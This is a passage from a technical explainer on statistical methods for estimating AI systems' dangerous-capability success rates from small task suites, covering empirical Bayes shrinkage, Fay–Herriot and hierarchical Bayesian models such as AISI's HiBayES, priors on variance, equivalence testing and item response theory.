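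The limit also reduces the worst-case error for any one member. Under the original formula, an unlucky combination of true values can make a single player's expected squared error 4.6 times that of his plain average. The stricter limit reduces this to 1.5 times while keeping 80% of the savings. In this season, though, the limit made the estimate worse for Munson, who had the largest error under every method. His record had been far too low, so strong shrinkage helped him.

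### Shrinking towards a prediction

Clemente's history could have entered the calculation as a better target. Instead of pulling every member towards the same average, one can pull each towards a value that a regression predicts from what is known about it. Fay and Herriot did this in 1979 to estimate average incomes in small places, and the Fay–Herriot model is now the standard one in small area estimation. Writing zᵢ for the known characteristic of member i,

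θᵢ = a + b zᵢ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, A)

estimate for member i = wᵢ θ̂ᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)(a + b zᵢ), with wᵢ = A / (A + σᵢ²)

The formula for the weight is unchanged, but A now measures how far true rates scatter around the regression line, which is less than their scatter around a single average if z helps predict them. Each member also has its own sampling variance, so the same calculation can include systems tested on different numbers of tasks.

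Suppose that success rates in the cyber suite have risen steadily with release date, and that the trend predicts 42% for the new system. Suppose also that true rates scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that A = 0.0025. Then

w = 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.2

estimate = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.436

The 95% interval is 35% to 52%. The estimate is higher than the 40% from simple pooling, and more believable for a system that is newer than the rest. The probability of being above the threshold is still about 8%, because the interval narrowed as the estimate rose. Four fifths of the estimate now comes from the trend line, so if the new system departs from the trend, the 24 tasks will do little to correct the estimate. The formula also gives the same weight to a system that is unusual as to one that had a lucky draw of tasks. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small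 Area Estimation* (2026) identifies this weakness in the Fay–Herriot model generally.

### Tests on AI systems

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of these methods on language systems. It pools across topics instead of across systems, using a system's results on other topics to help estimate its accuracy on, for example, questions about running. The study used four small systems (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B, Phi-3 Mini and OpenLLaMA-3B) and twelve multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU (academic subjects), HellaSwag (common sense) and part of BIG-bench (a large mixed collection). Three more tests required the systems to write out their answers.

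For each dataset, the researchers drew a small sample, with as few as ten questions in the smaller topics, and estimated each system's accuracy on each topic in three ways. The first estimate was the plain score. The second was the prediction of a regression on the question text, the system's stated confidence, and indicators for the system and the task. The third was the weighted average of the first two. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full dataset.

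On the multiple-choice datasets, the mean squared error of the pooled estimates was on average 30% lower than that of the plain scores and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower. Most had coverage above 90%, although the method guarantees 95% coverage only on average across topics.

Pooling still reduced error when topics had more questions. The typical ratio of pooled error to plain error was 0.81 with ten questions in every topic and 0.86 with 50. For the regression alone, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.52, because its bias stays the same while the noise in the plain scores shrinks. Pooling protects against this by giving more weight to each topic's own data as the number of questions grows.

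Pooling made the estimates worse only on BIG-bench text generation, where the mean squared error was 0.0010 for the plain scores and 0.0016 for the pooled estimates, or typical errors of 3.2 and 4.0 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues found that most BIG-bench topics in their main test were large, which leaves little noise to remove. The regression on the text-generation tasks was also very inaccurate, with a mean squared error of 0.0195, and even a small weight on such a prediction adds some error. Pooling helped on the other two written tests and cut the error by more than half on one of them, SQuAD 2.0.

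The regression was useful mainly because its inputs included the system's identity and confidence. Removing the information about the questions made little difference. In effect, the method pulled the estimate for each topic towards the system's general level, which works if a system is about equally good at everything.

Two years later, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested the Fay–Herriot model on a system with less even abilities. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 on 34 types of task, using about 27 questions for each, and repeated this with 100 samples. The typical error of the plain scores was 8.2 percentage points. Pulling the scores towards a common average hardly improved on that. A regression on how often earlier systems had solved each type of question reduced the error to 6.7 points.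 The best version, which also used the earlier systems' results on individual questions and grouped related task types, reduced it to 5.9. Compared with the plain scores, these last two methods cut the squared error by a third and almost a half.

The formula for w explains why the common average gave a disappointing result. If accuracy varies between task types with a standard deviation of, say, 25 points, then A is 0.0625, while the sampling variance is about 0.007. The plain score then gets a weight of 0.90, and pooling can remove only a tenth of the squared error. A good predictor makes pooling worthwhile by reducing A. But Kawano and colleagues found that predictors are hard to judge in advance. Two earlier systems matched Phi-4's individual answers about equally well (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33), yet the basic Fay–Herriot model had an error of 7.2 points with one and 7.8 with the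 other.

Both studies used short questions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. They analysed 29,923 runs from nine agent benchmarks, covering 54 configurations of underlying AIs and 13 scaffolds, the software that connects an AI to its tools. They used a statistical model to estimate each AI's general ability and separate effects for benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds, with partial pooling for all of them. They then compared the resulting ranking of the AIs with their ranking on four benchmarks left out of the analysis.

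The measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The pooled abilities averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the nine benchmark scores. Without ties, that is agreement on about 89% of pairs instead of 73%. The improvement appeared on all four outside benchmarks, but each comparison involved only six to 20 AIs, and the intervals are wide. In the smallest comparison, the interval for the simple average ran from −0.5 to 0.85.

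A threshold decision also needs more than a correct ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Their result supports pooling for agents in general, but the gains that Fogliato and Kawano measured may not carry over to a suite of 24 long tasks.

### Estimating the between-system variance

All these studies had dozens of topics or systems from which to estimate A. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities may have only four or eight comparable earlier systems, and empirical Bayes is fragile with so few.

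Since the observed scores have variance A + σ², the usual estimate subtracts the noise from the observed variance:

Â = V / (k − 1) − σ²

If the sampling variances differ, their average replaces σ². Hull and Kolesár applied this method to 172 combinations of elementary school and grade in North Carolina. The schools' estimated effects on test scores had a standard deviation of 0.121, which the subtraction reduced to 0.109.

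With few members, the subtraction can produce a negative number, which is impossible for a variance. The usual remedy is to *truncate* the estimate, replacing negative values with zero. But if Â is zero, so is the weight on the system's own score. The estimate for the new system is then the group's average, even if the system solved all 24 tasks. The formula for the posterior variance also gives zero, so the interval has no width.

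One can work out how often this happens. If the scores are normal with equal sampling variances, V / (A + σ²) follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The estimate is zero when V / (k − 1) is no larger than σ², that is, when

χ² ≤ (k − 1) × σ² / (A + σ²)

Suppose the true A equals σ², so the correct weight is one half. With four systems, the condition is that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at most 1.5, which has a probability of 32%. The probability falls to 16% with eight systems, 10% with 12 and 4% with 20. So an evaluator with four earlier systems has almost one chance in three of concluding that systems do not differ at all and giving the new system's results no weight. Dividing V by k instead of k − 1, as Hull and Kolesár do with their much larger groups, would raise that chance to 43%.

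The error can also go in the other direction. With four systems and a true value of 0.01, the middle 95% of Â estimates runs from 0 to 0.052, so the weight on the new system's score could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

Suppose eight earlier systems each attempted 24 tasks, and seven of them solved 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 10. The table shows how much the estimate for the new system, which solved 12, depends on the number the eighth solved. The sampling variance of the new system's score is 0.01 in every case.

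| Solved by the eighth system | Usual Â | New system's rate | Adjusted Â | New system's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0055 | 37% | 0.016 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 32% | 0.011 | 40% |
| 8 | 0 | 28% | 0.009 | 38% |

The usual estimate for the new system changes by nine points depending on whether a different system solves or fails four tasks. About two of those points come from the change in the group's average, and the rest come from the change in Â.

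The adjusted figures use a method from Li and Lahiri (2010), *An adjusted maximum likelihood method for solving small area estimation problems*. They note that standard methods frequently estimate a variance of zero when the true variance is positive, which shrinks the results too far. To avoid this, they multiply the likelihood, which measures how well each value of A fits the scores, by A. The product is zero at A = 0, so it peaks at a positive value of A. The table uses the restricted likelihood, a version that allows for the group's average also being an estimate.

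The adjusted results are steadier, but they lean towards too little pooling. If four systems had exactly the spread expected when A = 0.01, the same calculation would give an Â of 0.073 and a weight of 0.88 on the new system's score. Survey statisticians regard this as cautious. *Comparison of some positive variance estimators for the Fay-Herriot small area model*, a Statistics Canada article, calls a positive estimate conservative because it always leaves some weight on the direct evidence. For a dangerous capability, too little pooling is cautious only if the new system scored above its predecessors, because if it scored below them, less pooling lowers the estimate of the danger.

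Even when Â is a good estimate, the interval is too narrow because the formula treats μ and A as known. The error in μ is easy to include. With eight earlier systems, the group's average has a variance of (A + σ²) / 8 = 0.0025. The estimate gives this average a weight of 1 − w = 0.5, so its error adds 0.5² × 0.0025 to the posterior variance and widens the interval from 26–54% to 25–55%. The error in A is harder to include and usually matters more. Rao and Rao describe corrections for both, but these are approximations that improve as the number of groups grows, so they are least reliable with only four or eight systems.

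If four scores do not reveal the spread, no formula can recover it, and the estimate depends largely on the choice of method. *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013) proposes another correction that keeps the estimate above zero, and shows that it amounts to a weak prior on the spread. Since an evaluator has to assume something about A anyway, they can state the assumption as a prior and average over all plausible values of A instead of picking one. This requires a full hierarchical model, and it generally gives better-calibrated intervals than plugging in a single estimate, according to *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026).

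## Building a full hierarchical Bayesian model

A full hierarchical model averages the pooled estimate over every plausible spread between systems, giving more weight to spreads that fit the scores better. It can also pool at several levels. But the evaluator must specify more assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal when there are few tasks.

The main example is HiBayES, a framework that AISI published in 2025. It comes with a free software package, which is still in development according to its *Getting Started* guide.

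### From counts to effects

Suppose the 24 cyber tasks cover three domains with eight tasks each (web applications, compiled programs and cryptography), and the new system solved 7, 4 and 1 of them. The first line of the model connects these counts to success rates. For system s in domain d,

x_sd ~ Binomial(n_sd, p_sd)

This is correct if the tasks are random draws from the domain and the system attempts each task once. Repeated runs need a different first line, discussed below with the GAIA benchmark.

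The second line adds up several effects on the log-odds scale:

ln( p_sd / (1 − p_sd) ) = μ + a_s + b_d + c_sd

Here μ is the general level and the other terms are departures from it. Each batch of terms has a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation τ that the model estimates:

a_s ~ N(0, τ_a²), b_d ~ N(0, τ_b²), c_sd ~ N(0, τ_c²)

If domains have subdomains, each of those gets a term too.

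| Term | What it measures | What it borrows from |
|---|---|---|
| System, a_s | How good the system is overall | The other systems |
| Domain, b_d | How easy the domain is for systems in general | The other domains |
| Subdomain | How much easier the subdomain is than the rest of its domain | The other subdomains |
| System-by-domain, c_sd | How much better the system does in the domain than a_s and b_d predict | The other pairs of system and domain |

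Borrowing works the same way in every row. A smaller τ pulls the terms in a batch closer to zero, which moves each member's estimate away from its own data and toward what the rest of the model predicts.

### The system-by-domain term

The term c_sd lets systems have different strengths and weaknesses across domains, although it adds a separate quantity for every system-domain pair. Without it, systems differ only in their overall level. If the three domains were equally hard for earlier systems, the model without c_sd estimates the same rate for the new system in all three, even though that system solved seven web tasks and one cryptography task.

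The next table shows the most probable rate in each domain for different spreads of this term, with the system's overall level held at 50%.

| Spread τ_c | Web applications (7 of 8) | Cryptography (1 of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (term left out) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 74% | 26% |
| No pooling | 88% | 13% |

A safety evaluator would especially want to notice a system that is dangerous in one domain and weak in the others. Leaving out the term means assuming, before seeing any results, that no such system exists.

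The term also limits how much precision additional tasks can add. In their analysis of agents, Hardy and colleagues included a similar term for each pair of AI and benchmark, which they treated as an advantage that would not carry over to a new benchmark. The variance this term adds to an AI's estimated general ability is inversely proportional to the number of benchmarks and does not depend on the number of tasks in each. With three domains and τ_c = 1, the standard error of a system's general level cannot fall below 1/√3 = 0.58 on the log-odds scale, however many tasks each domain has. Near a 50% success rate, that is about 14 percentage points. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking from 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 means that lasting differences in ability account for all the variation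 that affects the ranking.

### The levels in HiBayES

AISI's first example asks how well one system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, does in two domains. It has 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. With δ_j for the log-odds of success in domain j, the model is

x_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j), with ln( p_j / (1 − p_j) ) = δ_j

δ_j ~ N(m, τ_domain²), with m = μ + τ_overall × z

μ ~ N(0, 1), z ~ N(0, 1)

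τ_overall ~ HalfNormal(0.5), τ_domain ~ HalfNormal(0.1)

A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, and the number in brackets is the standard deviation of the full curve. Under HalfNormal(0.1), spreads near zero are therefore the most plausible, and a spread above 0.3 has a probability of 0.3%.

The estimated success rates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because five sixths of them test reasoning. The model's estimate is more useful if the evaluator cares about both domains equally.

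The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o in the same domains, now split into four subdomains with between 257 and 3,498 questions each. For system i, domain j and subdomain k,

system_i = μ + τ_system × z_i

domain_ij = system_i + τ_domain × z_ij

subdomain_ijk = domain_ij + τ_subdomain × z_ijk

The last line gives the log-odds of success. The priors are N(0, 1) for μ and every z, and HalfNormal(0.1) for each of the three spreads.

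Unlike the arrangement with a_s, b_d and c_sd, this one has no domain effect that the systems share. Each system has its own domain effects, so unusual profiles are possible, but one system's relative weakness in coding does not lower the coding estimate for the other. Results from one system inform the other's estimates only through the overall level, and the estimate for each domain draws mainly on the same system's results in the other domain. An evaluator with results from eight earlier systems on the same tasks would therefore discard much of the information about which domains are hard.

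The results agreed with ordinary t-tests. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems (47–53% against 34–40%), and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (80–83% against 75–78%). AISI adds that the ordinary standard errors are narrower than the model's intervals and could make readers overconfident, but it compares one standard error with a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide for any method. In the first example, the usual 95% interval runs from 44% to 50% for the coding questions and from 83% to 85% for the reasoning questions. With this many questions, pooling barely changed the uncertainty about each domain.

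HiBayES relies on labels that assign each question to a domain and subdomain. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) tried to do without labels by grouping prompts with similar wording and giving each group a single success rate. They tested this method on four sets of adversarial prompts and two small systems, with 25 runs of each. Its prediction errors on held-out data were 4% to 73% lower than those of simpler methods. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the effective number of prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

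In one set, the interval narrowed from 22–40% to 24–28%, even though fewer independent prompts would be expected to widen it. This method's overall rate is the average over the groups in the set, so its interval, like that of Hariri and colleagues, does not cover unseen tasks. An evaluator could still use the grouping if the model treats the groups themselves as draws from a distribution.

### The prior on the spread sets the amount of borrowing

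On the log-odds scale, an observed share from n tasks has a sampling variance of about 1 / (n p(1 − p)). With ten tasks and a success rate near 50%, that is 0.4. The weight formula from empirical Bayes then gives the share of a domain's own deviation that survives pooling:

τ² / (τ² + 0.4)

With a spread of 0.1, this is 0.01 / 0.41, or about 2%. The table gives the same calculation for other spreads and numbers of tasks.

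| Spread | 10 tasks | 24 tasks | 257 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 6% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 27% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 60% | 94% |
| 1 | 71% | 86% | 98% |

AISI's first two examples use a HalfNormal(0.1) prior for the spread between domains. The coding and reasoning results are 1.8 apart in log-odds, far more than this prior makes plausible, but the data from thousands of questions outweighed it. With only ten tasks per domain, the same prior would produce nearly the same estimate for every domain, almost regardless of the results.

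Near 50%, a spread of 0.1 on the log-odds scale is a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The hypothetical earlier systems have a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 30%, which is a spread of about 0.10 / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.48. A HalfNormal(0.1) prior practically excludes a spread that large.

*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) gives the best-known advice on this choice. Gelman recommends starting with a uniform prior on the standard deviation τ, and expects it to work well unless there are fewer than about five groups. Gelman's example uses experiments in eight schools on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Under a uniform prior, most of the posterior for the spread between schools lay below 20 points, which is believable on a test scored from 200 to 800. With only the first three schools, the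 posterior had a long tail of unreasonably large spreads, which lead to too little pooling. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points removed most of that tail.

The half-Cauchy has the same general shape as the half-normal but falls off much more slowly. It gives a 20% probability to a spread more than three times its scale, while the half-normal gives 0.3%. If the scores clearly show a large spread, a half-Cauchy prior lets the estimate follow them. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue for it as the default where the model needs a proper prior (one whose total probability is 1). By 2018, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, preferred a half-normal with a scale of 1, which is ten times as wide as the one in HiBayES's first examples.

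With one or two groups, a uniform prior fails altogether, because the posterior puts no limit on the spread and the model does no pooling. Gelman finds this reasonable in a sense, since two groups give little information about how much to pool. AISI's first two examples also have two domains each.

The effect on a threshold decision can be large. Take the eight earlier systems from the empirical-Bayes example that solved 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 10 of 24 tasks, for which the usual subtraction gave a between-system variance of zero and an estimate of 28% for the new system. A full model that includes the new system's 12 out of 24 gives approximately these results:

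| Prior on the spread | Estimate | 95% interval | Chance of exceeding 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfNormal(0.1) | 33% | 26–42% | under 0.1% |
| HalfNormal(0.5) | 37% | 27–53% | 5% |
| Uniform | 38% | 27–56% | 8% |

The two wider priors give nearly the same estimate. The narrow one leaves almost no probability that the system has crossed the threshold, and neither the tasks nor the earlier systems justify that certainty. An evaluator should therefore report the estimate under at least two priors on the spread, to show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

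### Fitting and checking

No formula gives the posterior of a model like this, so software draws a large sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler moves through possible values of all the unknowns, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A 95% interval for a success rate is the range that holds 95% of the draws. AISI runs four separate chains. In each, it discards the first 2,000 steps as warm-up and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000 draws.

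When τ is close to zero, the effects in that batch must fall within a very narrow range, and a sampler whose steps are the right size elsewhere will keep missing it. HiBayES therefore writes a domain's effect as a mean plus τ × z, with z always on the same standard scale. Statisticians call this a non-centred parameterisation.

AISI uses four checks to decide whether the chains have converged on the posterior:

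- There should be almost no *divergences*, which are steps where the sampler's numerical approximation breaks down.
- R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation inside them, should be close to 1. A higher value means that the chains are exploring different regions.
- The effective number of draws should be at least as large as the number of draws in one chain. Successive draws resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent ones.
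- Plots of the chains should show them mixing, with no drifts or long flat stretches.

A model can pass all four checks and still be wrong, because they test only whether the computer has found the model's posterior. *Posterior predictive checks* test the model itself by comparing new results simulated from the fitted model with the real ones. AISI includes this step in its workflow but does not demonstrate it.

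The 7, 4 and 1 profile shows how such a check works. Without a system-by-domain term, the model gives the new system about a 50% chance of success on every task. In simulations of three domains of eight tasks at that rate, the best and worst domains differ by six or more successes only 1.2% of the time. The real difference was six, so the model does not adequately capture the spread between domains, and the term should go back in. An evaluator who checked only the total would have found nothing wrong, because the model reproduces 12 out of 24 well.

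A similar check before fitting helps the evaluator choose priors. The evaluator simulates results from the priors alone and asks whether real systems could produce similar ones. Under HalfNormal(0.1), nearly all the simulated systems would have much the same success rate in every domain, which anyone who has tested a few systems would find odd.

### The agent example

AISI's third example is the closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation. It uses GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants with 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty. AISI tested o1 and o3-mini with different amounts of reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 without reasoning. It ran each task ten times.

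Most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 100%, which a plain binomial model handles badly because it gives all similar tasks the same rate. AISI therefore used a *beta-binomial* model, in which every task has its own success probability θ, drawn from a Beta distribution around the predicted rate p:

x ~ Binomial(r, θ), with θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

Here r is the number of runs and φ measures how closely tasks follow the prediction. The correlation between two runs on the same task is 1 / (φ + 1), which is the ρ in the design effect. A φ of 0.5 gives a correlation of two thirds, as METR's results for GPT-5 suggested.

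*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses beta-binomial and related models for repeated runs of a single system. Given the distribution of θ, one can calculate other measures without further runs. For example, with p = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, the chance of solving a randomly chosen task ten times out of ten is 28%, compared with 0.1% if every task had a 50% chance of success on each run.

The rest of the GAIA model is a sum on the log-odds scale:

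ln( p / (1 − p) ) = system_i + difficulty_d + γ_id × reasoning effort + task_j

The spreads have these priors:

| Quantity | Prior on its spread |
|---|---|
| Systems | HalfNormal(0.5) |
| Tasks | HalfNormal(0.5) |
| Difficulty levels | HalfNormal(0.1) |
| Effects of reasoning, γ | HalfNormal(0.1) |
| Overall level | HalfNormal(1) |

The priors for systems and tasks are thus five times wider than those in the first two examples, and more suitable for a small suite. The prior for difficulty levels is harder to defend, because HalfNormal(0.1) implies that the levels barely differ, although the benchmark grades its tasks as easy, medium and hard. The narrow prior for γ has almost no effect, because the model as written gives each combination of system and difficulty its own mean for γ, with the prior N(0, 1). The model therefore shares almost no information between its estimates of the effects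 of reasoning.

The model has no separate term for a system that is unusually good at hard tasks. The effect of reasoning can vary by system and difficulty, so it may absorb some of that advantage, which would then look like an effect of reasoning. A safety evaluator who reused this model should add the missing term.

AISI chose between models using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new data. The beta-binomial model with reasoning effort beat binomial models with and without it, which AISI takes as evidence that reasoning effort matters. But the beta-binomial model differs from the simplest model in both its distribution and its inclusion of reasoning effort, so comparing those two alone cannot show which change helped. The estimated effects of reasoning effort are better evidence, since they were clearly above zero for o3-mini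 at every difficulty and for o1 on all but the hard tasks.

WAIC also measures how well the model predicts results for systems and tasks much like those already in the data. A more relevant test for a new system is to leave out all of one earlier system's results and see how well the model predicts them from the other systems' results.

AISI says that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but it did not test this in any of its examples. The GAIA example had only ten runs per task, but it had 11,650 runs in total and at least 789 for each system. The other examples had hundreds or thousands of questions in every group. Unlike Bowyer and colleagues, AISI did not simulate small evaluations with known success rates. It supports its claim mainly by citing textbooks.

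The claim is still partly right. A hierarchical model will always produce a stable estimate from 20 data points because the priors and the other groups supply the information the data lack. Its accuracy depends on how close the assumed spread is to the real one.

### When two systems are equivalent

An evaluator may want to show that a new system is no more capable than one already released. AISI proposes comparing the two systems' 95% intervals. If the intervals do not overlap, the systems differ. If they overlap partly, the result is inconclusive. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the systems perform equally well.

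The last part of the rule is wrong, because a wide posterior overlaps with almost any other. Suppose the old system solved 5 of 10 tasks and the new one solved 65 of 100. With uniform priors, the intervals are 23–77% and 55–74%. The second lies inside the first, so under the rule the systems count as equivalent. But there is about a 63% chance that the new system's success rate is more than ten percentage points higher, and only about a 33% chance that the two rates are within ten points of each other.

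The rule also discounts good evidence. If the systems had solved 500 and 510 of 1,000 tasks, their intervals would be equally wide and offset by one percentage point. The rule counts such partial overlap as inconclusive, although the true rates would almost certainly be within six points of each other.

The right quantity for comparing two systems is the posterior of the difference between their success rates. Each draw from the sampler contains a success rate for both systems, so the evaluator can get this posterior by subtracting one from the other in every draw. This also accounts for any correlation between the two estimates, which pooling usually creates. The evaluator chooses beforehand how large a difference would matter, say five percentage points, and reports the share of draws in which the difference is smaller than that in either direction. To show only that the new system is no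 more dangerous within that margin, the evaluator counts the draws in which its success rate is less than five points higher.

### Pooling in a trial with people

The laboratory trial of AI help for novices, which CSIS cited, shows what a hierarchical model adds to a real safety study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI (77). The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The main outcome was completing the middle three, called the core sequence.

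The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Instead, 5 people in the internet group (6.6%) and 4 in the AI group (5.2%) completed the sequence. The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79. This estimate is very uncertain because only nine people succeeded.

| Outcome | Observed risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
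| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| Core sequence | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but four of the five tasks had ratios above 1, which suggested a common effect too small to detect in any single task. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted four Bayesian models after the main analysis. Two treated the tasks separately and two partially pooled them. One model of each kind also had a term for each participant's skill, since somebody who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at another.

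They chose between the models using *leave-one-out cross-validation*, which scores a model by the log probability it gives to each result when fitted to all the other results. Higher scores are better.

| | Tasks separate | Tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Without participant skill | −364.9 | −362.7 |
| With participant skill | −310.8 | −309.0 |

Adding participant skill improved the score by about 54 points, while pooling improved it by about 2. Spread over 765 results (153 people, five tasks each), the 2-point gain means the pooled model gave each result only about 0.2% more probability. The scores therefore strongly support including the skill term but give hardly any reason to prefer pooling the tasks to modelling them separately. The case for pooling has to rest on the judgement that AI would help to a similar degree with different laboratory tasks.

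The chosen model, which included pooling and skill, estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. For a new task of the same kind, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI would help.

The estimate for the core sequence moved from below 1 to above 1 without new data. The model predicts each participant's chances on the three tasks and derives the chance of completing all three from those predictions, rather than from the nine people who finished. Two of the three tasks had ratios above 1, and pooling pulls the third, cloning, towards the rest. Hong and colleagues found that the other three models gave broadly similar overall effects but different effects for individual tasks. This suggests that the shift from 0.79 came more from using all the task results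 than from partial pooling.

The figure for a new task depends most on the assumptions, because it requires an estimate of how much the effect of AI varies between tasks, and that estimate comes from only five tasks. Gelman warns against relying on a uniform prior with fewer than about five groups (here, tasks). Hong and colleagues describe their priors as weakly informative. To rely on the upper limit of 2.62, a reader would need to see how much it changes under a wider prior on the variation between tasks.

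## Estimating task difficulty and system ability together

Most of the models so far treated the tasks within a domain as interchangeable. But once several systems have attempted the same tasks, their results also indicate how difficult each task is. If seven of eight earlier systems solved one task and none solved another, the second is probably harder, and a good score on tasks like it is stronger evidence of high ability. *Item response theory*, which grew out of school and aptitude testing, uses these results to estimate each system's ability and each task's difficulty together.

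### The Rasch model

The simplest model of this kind comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. If system s has ability a_s and task i has difficulty d_i, then its chance p of solving the task follows

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a_s − d_i

A system whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. One more point of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every task. The probability of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to all abilities and difficulties leaves it unchanged. The evaluator therefore has to choose a zero point, such as the average difficulty.

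The earlier systems in the cyber example average 30%. Suppose they are about equally able and solve 45% of the easier 12 tasks and 15% of the harder 12. In log-odds these rates are −0.20 and −1.73, so the two halves differ in difficulty by 1.53. The evaluator has time to run the new system only on the harder half, and it solves 6 of the 12. Its log-odds on that half are 0, so on the easier half they should be 1.53, which is a success rate of 82%. The estimate for the whole suite is the average of the two halves, 66%. If the system had solved 6 of the easier 12 instead, the estimate would have been 34%. A score of 6 out of 12 can therefore put a system on either side of the 50% threshold, depending on which tasks it was given. Twelve tasks is still a small sample, and the 95% interval around the 66% estimate runs from 42% to 85%.

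When every system attempts every task once, task difficulties don't affect the ranking. The likelihood for a system's ability depends on its results only through the number of tasks it solved, so two systems that each solved 12 tasks get the same estimate, whichever 12 they solved. A system that solved the 12 hardest tasks doesn't get a higher estimate, because its failures on all the easier ones offset its successes on the hard ones.

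Results from eight earlier systems give only a rough estimate of any one task's difficulty. If half of the systems solved the task, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 log-odds, and if all of them failed, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. A hierarchical version of the model solves this by shrinking each difficulty estimate towards the mean. Errors in the individual estimates also partly cancel when the evaluator adds up a system's results over many tasks.

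The model makes the strong assumption that the gap in log-odds of success between two systems is the same on every task. It therefore cannot represent a system that does better on the tasks other systems usually fail than on the ones they usually pass.

### How little a nearly solved task adds

For one run with result x (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), the log-likelihood is

x(a − d) − ln( 1 + exp(a − d) )

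Differentiating twice with respect to a gives −p(1 − p). This measures how sharply the likelihood peaks, and so how precisely the result fixes the ability. Statisticians call p(1 − p) the *information* in the result. For independent tasks of known difficulty, the information adds up, and

standard error of a = 1 / √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) )

A task that the system solves half the time carries information of 0.25, and one it solves 95% of the time carries 0.0475. With 24 even-odds tasks, the total is 6 and the standard error is 0.41. If the system nearly always solves 20 of them and has even odds on the other four, the total is

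20 × 0.0475 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.95

and the standard error is 0.72. The 20 nearly solved tasks together contribute slightly less than the other four.

| Chance of solving each task | Information per task | Tasks needed for a standard error of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 24 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 38 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 67 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 127 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 607 |

A score near 100% gives a precise estimate of how often the system solves tasks as easy as these, but a poor estimate of how it would do on harder ones. The earlier formula for sampling variance applies to the first estimate, so the two formulas are consistent. On 24 tasks, the earlier formula gives the success rate a standard error of 4.4 percentage points at a true rate of 95%, against 10.2 at 50%. If an attacker's real targets are harder than the suite, the evaluator needs to know how the system would do on harder tasks.

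Comparisons between two systems have the same problem. Under the Rasch model, if exactly one of the two systems solves a task, the odds that it was the first are exp(a₁ − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the systems' abilities, whatever the task's difficulty. Tasks that both systems solve don't affect the comparison. If both solve the same 20 of 24 tasks, only the other four can show which system is better.

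An evaluator who wants to know whether a system has reached a threshold should write tasks that a system exactly at the threshold would have about a 50% chance of solving. Tasks that every system solves cost money to run and barely affect the estimate.

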